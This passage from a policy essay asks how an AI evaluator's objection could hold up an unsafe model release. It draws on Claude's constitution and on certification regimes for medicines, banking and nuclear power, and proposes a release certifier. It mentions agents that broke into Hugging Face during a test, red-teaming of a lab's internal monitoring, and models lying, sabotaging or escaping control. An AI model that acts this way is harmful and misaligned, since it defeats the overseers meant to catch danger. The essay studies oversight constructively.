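Besides refusing, Claude has fewer options than a professional. It should raise concerns openly with the people it works for, and report dangerous behaviour by other AI systems to them. But it must not resist by lying, sabotaging the work or escaping human control. Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic accepts that such reports could be justified in principle, but it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, and it worries about the damage a mistake could do.

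That caution is reasonable, because a model that serves millions of people could wrongly accuse many of them, and it often can't check whether a suspicious document is genuine. But the caution also means that a lab that gave Claude the evaluator's job would lose someone who could call the state attorney general. If the lab asked Claude to leave Monday's result out of the summary, the constitution's strict rules on honesty would give Claude good grounds to refuse. If a manager then wrote the summary herself, Claude could do little more.

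Copies of a model are also poor substitutes for independent colleagues. They have the same training, so if one copy complies with a request, the others probably will too, and asking 20 of them adds little protection. If they all refuse, a lab can try rewording the request, retraining the model or using a different one. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model inside the company might follow other rules. Anthropic can also revise the constitution, as it can its safety framework.

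## What kind of personal duty could hold up an unsafe release?

An AI model that refuses to hide a test result can't stop a manager from releasing the product, and neither can a human evaluator at today's labs. Would another profession's rules give her more power to stop it? Suppose she has a little more time than before, and her tests finish on a Monday, ten days before the planned release. Her manager overrules her that afternoon.

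The table applies five sets of rules to her. The rules for engineers, doctors and auditors don't cover AI evaluators, so those rows use hypothetical versions that do. ACM's code and California law may already apply to her.

| Rules | Must do | May do | Risk if she stays silent | Risk if she speaks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineer (NSPE's code, where a state board has adopted similar rules) | Tell her employer and any other appropriate authority; refuse to seal work that breaches standards | Decide which authority is appropriate | Discipline, including loss of her licence | Her job |
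| Doctor (General Medical Council) | Tell a senior manager, then a regulator if managers don't do enough | Go public as a last resort, after taking advice | Removal from the register | Her job, though British law protects many such reports |
| Auditor (Section 10A) | Through her firm, tell managers and directors about an illegal act, then the SEC if the board doesn't | Refuse to sign a clean opinion; resign | Fines or suspension | The client |
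| ACM member | Report signs of danger to "appropriate parties" | Refuse the work; blow the whistle if leaders don't act | Expulsion from ACM | Her job |
| Lab employee in California (SB 53 and general whistleblower law) | Nothing | Report a catastrophic danger inside the lab or to the government; refuse illegal work | No legal penalty | Her job, though she can sue if the law covers her report |

Engineers' and doctors' rules would require them to report an unsafe release to someone outside the lab, but no American authority has a clear legal power to stop the release in response. Auditors' rules come closest to holding up a release, because a listed company needs an auditor's signature.

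A personal duty can hold up a release only if it applies to a step the lab can't skip. Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear power have each set up part of such a system.

### Medicines: no certificate, no sale

In the European Union, a company can't sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. This is a named specialist, often a pharmacist, who works for the manufacturer or importer and has the education and experience that EU law demands. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out how a batch reaches the market:

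1. The factory makes and tests the batch. It has to follow the marketing authorisation, the official approval that specifies what the medicine contains and how to make it.
2. The Qualified Person makes sure that the batch complies. He can delegate 21 listed checks, which range from supplier audits to unfinished investigations, but he needs continuing assurance that he can rely on the people and systems involved.
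3. He records the certification in a register, which inspectors can examine for at least five years.
4. The company moves the batch into saleable stock. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site.

The Qualified Person may still certify a batch if something unexpected happened during manufacture, provided that the medicine and its ingredients meet their specifications and an assessment finds the effect on quality and safety negligible. Someone with the same discretion over AI releases could accept a test that was run three days late, but not a failed test.

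The EU directive behind these rules also requires member states to enforce Qualified Persons' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. A code can matter here because the law allows only the people bound by the code to perform a particular act.

It is hard to say how many bad batches Qualified Persons have stopped. Every manufacturer needs one, so there is no comparison group, and a refusal normally stays inside the company. Failures are easier to find. In 2018 European regulators recalled many blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan because an ingredient from a Chinese factory contained a probable carcinogen. The contamination began with a change in the manufacturing process years earlier. Qualified Persons had to certify those batches before sale, but the routine tests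 didn't cover that impurity.

The certificate, the register and the quarantine could all fit an AI release, but the marketing authorisation is harder to copy. A Qualified Person confirms that each batch matches a medicine that regulators have already judged safe enough to sell, whereas nobody outside the lab has made that judgment about a new model.

### Banking: the executive answers for the decision

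Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes the people who run a firm personally accountable for their decisions. It began with banks in 2016, after a parliamentary inquiry found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the industry's failures by pleading ignorance or collective responsibility. A regulator must approve each senior manager before she takes the job, and a written statement lists what she is responsible for. The regulator can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the regulator shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. She also has a duty to tell regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know.

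In April 2018 the bank TSB made a choice much like a release decision when it moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready. Many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances of readiness without making sure that the bank tested them properly.

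Regulators have also used the regime to protect a whistleblower. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. He kept his job, but a similar rule would still give a lab's chief executive a personal reason to leave dissenting evaluators alone.

The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weak. Most firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, that conduct had improved, but firms have a reason to say that to their regulator. Fines of senior managers have been rare, and Abarca's came five years after the event. A bank can switch on a new system without anyone certifying it, so the regime works only if executives fear the consequences.

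The written statement of responsibilities is the useful part for an AI lab. If the chief executive's statement included the decision to release a model, she would have to show what she did about the evaluator's warning. At present she can accept the risk, and the company pays if the release goes badly.

### Nuclear power: a written objection that gets a written answer

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, often disagree about safety. Employees who help write or review a draft can file a non-concurrence, which NRC guidance describes as a formal way to communicate disagreement with the document. Once the agency has settled its position, they can challenge it by submitting a differing professional opinion.

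Under the process in NRC (2023), the employee describes the position she disputes, the danger she sees and what she would do instead. A panel, normally of three people, then reviews her case. One member comes from a list she can supply, and none should have authority over her. Her motives shouldn't be a factor in the review. A senior official then decides and has to explain the decision to her in writing. She can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. She can do all this during working hours, and when the case closes she can ask the agency to consider publishing the file.

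The panel's findings don't bind the official who decides, and the employee must carry on with her assigned work even if she loses. The procedure is also slow, with targets of 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, about ten months in all. Screening alone has a target of ten business days, so if a lab copied the timetable, the evaluator's model would be on sale before anyone had agreed to consider her objection. Senior officials can act sooner if an objection seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, but they don't have to pause.

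Some people who used these procedures regretted it. In a 2013 survey of staff who had filed non-concurrences, 75 percent said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32 percent thought managers had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The percentages reflect the beliefs of a small group, since few people file non-concurrences. The agency's inspector general had earlier confirmed that several objectors received lower ratings soon after objecting, but could not establish that the objections caused this.

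Surveys of the whole workforce are more encouraging. The NRC's own study of reprisal, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), cites a 2015 survey in which about 62 percent of employees were willing to use the procedures. About 15 percent were unwilling, and 82 percent of those feared negative consequences. The share who thought it was safe to speak up had risen from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent. The study found no conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive. The agency stressed in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* that the study was not a consensus product, but it acted on seven of the nine recommendations, including one for neutral fact-finding when staff allege retaliation.

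None of these surveys measured how often an objection made a reactor safer. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, gives another reason for having the procedures. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep them even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a respectable reason, but an evaluator who thinks a model could help kill people also wants the objection to affect the decision to release it.

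Harrison also collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures, and the agency's tracking data confirmed complaints that the procedures were slow. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report similar complaints from a workshop of former NRC officials, who wanted the effort spent on each dispute to match its safety significance. Their organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants faster reactor licensing and so has a reason to dislike slow procedures for handling objections. The advice is still sound for a lab, where a panel shouldn't spend a week on a minor dispute such as the wording of a footnote.

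Outsiders can also use written objections later. In September 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray wrote to the agency asking for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on its current overhaul of nuclear rules (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could request these documents because staff have a recognised way to record dissent.

### What a release certifier would need

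A lab could combine these designs in one role, a release certifier. This would be a named person who must sign before a model can go into use. To hold up a release in practice, the certifier would need six things.

1. A written test standard. It would list the required tests, the results that block a release, and what happens when a test is inconclusive. "We can't rule it out" should mean a hold for the most serious dangers. An outside body would set the minimum, and a lab could be stricter. Once testing starts, the lab couldn't loosen the standard for that model.

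2. Access to results. The certifier would see the raw results as well as the summary, along with every written objection and the managers' replies. He could order a test to be repeated. Staff would have a duty to answer his questions fully, so an evaluator who did so couldn't lose her job for saying too much.

3. Legal power to withhold approval. The law would forbid a release without his certificate. The lab could also build the rule into its software, so that the system that puts a model into use needs his digital key. If he refused, the lab couldn't simply appoint somebody more obliging. Any replacement would need the regulator's approval and would have to read the refusal first.

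4. Job protection. He would serve a fixed term, and the lab would need the regulator's consent to dismiss him. His pay couldn't depend on release dates or on the company's share price. The NRC's experience suggests that a written ban on retaliation isn't enough, because a bad performance review is hard to trace to an objection. Someone outside the lab should therefore review his work.

5. An outside recipient. The regulator would hear about every refusal within one business day, through a channel secure enough for details of a dangerous capability. It would need technical staff of its own. Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test models. They found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards when the companies gave them access, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recount.

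6. An appeal. The lab could challenge a refusal, and an evaluator could challenge an approval. A standing panel of outside experts would decide within, say, five business days, and the model would stay where it was in the meantime.

The evaluator would then only have to report the full result and put her objection in writing. An outside body could discipline her for hiding a result. She wouldn't have to stop the release herself or guess which authority to call.

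Her ten days might begin on Monday, when she files her results and her objection. Her manager has until Wednesday to reply, and the certifier reads both on Thursday. He orders a second test over the weekend, and the model again breaks into well-defended software. On Tuesday he refuses to sign, and by Wednesday the regulator knows. On Thursday the lab appeals, and the model stays off the market while the panel reviews the evidence.

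### Can anyone certify a model yet?

Experts don't agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities or on how much risk is acceptable, so a certifier who had to declare a model "safe" would be guessing, and signing the declaration would make the guess look official.

He could certify the narrower claim that the lab ran every required test, that the summary reports the results honestly, and that the safeguards required for those results are in place and working. Competent people can check all of that today. These checks would have caught a lab that left out the evaluator's result.

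A narrow certificate can also miss a danger nobody thought to test for, as the valsartan certificates did. The certifier should therefore be able to impose a short hold, perhaps ten business days, for a serious danger outside the standard while the outside body decides whether to add a test. A time limit seems fair because he would be relying on his own judgment and not on a rule the lab knew in advance.

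### Would the employer capture or blame the certifier?

A certifier who works at the lab will have friends there and hear every day how much a delay would cost. He could keep quiet about a problem, as several of Boeing's authorized representatives did.

The regulator could employ certifiers itself. They would be more independent, but would know less about each model and might learn of problems late. As a compromise, the lab could pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the certifier, pay him and move him to another lab after a few years. He would still work inside the lab, where he could talk to evaluators over lunch. This wouldn't remove the social pressure, but the lab would no longer control his career.

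The lab might also use the certifier as a scapegoat. If a certified model caused a disaster, the chief executive could point to the certifier's signature. Certifiers might worry about this because Abarca is the only TSB executive known to have paid a fine over a failure that involved many people.

Medicines law partly addresses this by keeping ultimate responsibility for a product with the company that holds the marketing authorisation, whatever the Qualified Person signs. AI law could do the same for the lab and, borrowing from the banking regime, make the chief executive personally responsible for giving the certifier honest information and enough time. Certifiers should lose their positions for signing what they know to be false or for skipping the checks, but not for careful decisions that turn out badly, or sensible people will refuse the job.

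### Moving abroad, or never releasing the model

A lab might respond to a strict rule by moving its certifiers, or its whole testing team, to a country without such a rule. Medicines regulators dealt with this by attaching the duty to the place of sale. A company that makes pills in India and sells them in Germany still needs a Qualified Person in the EU to certify each batch. Unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country, somebody must also repeat the main laboratory tests in a member state.

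An AI law could likewise require a certificate before anyone sells access to a model in its territory, wherever the lab trained it. Some labs might stay out of a small market, but few could afford to give up sales in the EU or the United States. The rule would work badly for models with downloadable weights, because users can copy the weights across borders once one country allows their release.

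A duty to certify releases wouldn't apply when a lab uses a model only for its own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think some may never be released. Such a model could write code, run experiments and help train its successor for months before a certifier saw a release request.

A certifier who checks a model only before its public release would therefore act too late. The lab should need one certificate before staff use a model for ordinary work and another before customers can use it. Until it had the first certificate, the model would stay in quarantine like an uncertified batch of pills, isolated from the lab's other systems and open only to its testers. Stix and colleagues propose a team and an oversight board for the internal use of models, and the team could prepare the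 evidence the certifier needs.

Existing rules would give him little guidance. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require developers to report on internal use, but neither specifies which details to include. They suggest disclosing what tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, who can use it, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. A certifier could commission the same kind of attack before signing the first certificate.

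Requiring a certificate for use would still leave some danger during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before such a certificate would have been issued. For the most capable models, somebody also has to approve the test environment.

### Mistaken vetoes

A lab could give everyone who works on a model a veto over its release, instead of requiring only one person's signature. Management could then no longer get around a refusal by finding one willing person, but any one person could mistakenly block a safe release.

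Suppose that each of 50 people has a veto, and that each wrongly objects to a safe model 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects to a given safe model is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so at least one person would block it about 64 percent of the time. If a lab planned ten safe releases a year, about six would be blocked. Managers would soon look for ways around the rule, and people would stop taking vetoes seriously.

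As with refusals, colleagues don't decide independently, so the true figure would probably be lower. But people also differ in how cautious they are, and the most cautious of the 50 would decide whether each release went ahead.

A single certifier makes far fewer mistaken vetoes, but nobody else can stop a danger that he misses. The next table adds invented but plausible numbers. Each person fails to spot a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. When the lab appeals, the panel overturns 80 percent of mistaken refusals and 10 percent of justified ones.

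| Who can stop a release | Safe models wrongly blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 50 people | 64% | Almost none |
| One certifier | 2% | 20% |
| One certifier, with an appeal for the lab | 0.4% | 28% |

With an appeal, the lab with ten safe releases a year would have a mistaken veto upheld about once in 25 years. But the panel would also sometimes let through a model that the certifier was right to stop, so evaluators should be able to appeal too. If their appeals caught half of the dangerous models the certifier approved, the share of dangerous models released would fall from 28 to 18 percent, though there would be a few more mistaken vetoes.

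The other 49 people could still each send the certifier a written objection, which he would have to answer before signing. These objections would make him more likely to notice a danger, and a mistaken one would take him an hour to answer but would not block the release.

A mistaken refusal does less harm if the appeal is quick. Five business days is a short wait for most products, even in a competitive market. But the delay could do harm if the model would have helped defenders fix software flaws that attackers were already using. The panel should therefore be able to allow limited access for such purposes while it decides. A mistaken approval is harder to correct. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall downloaded weights or undo an attack.
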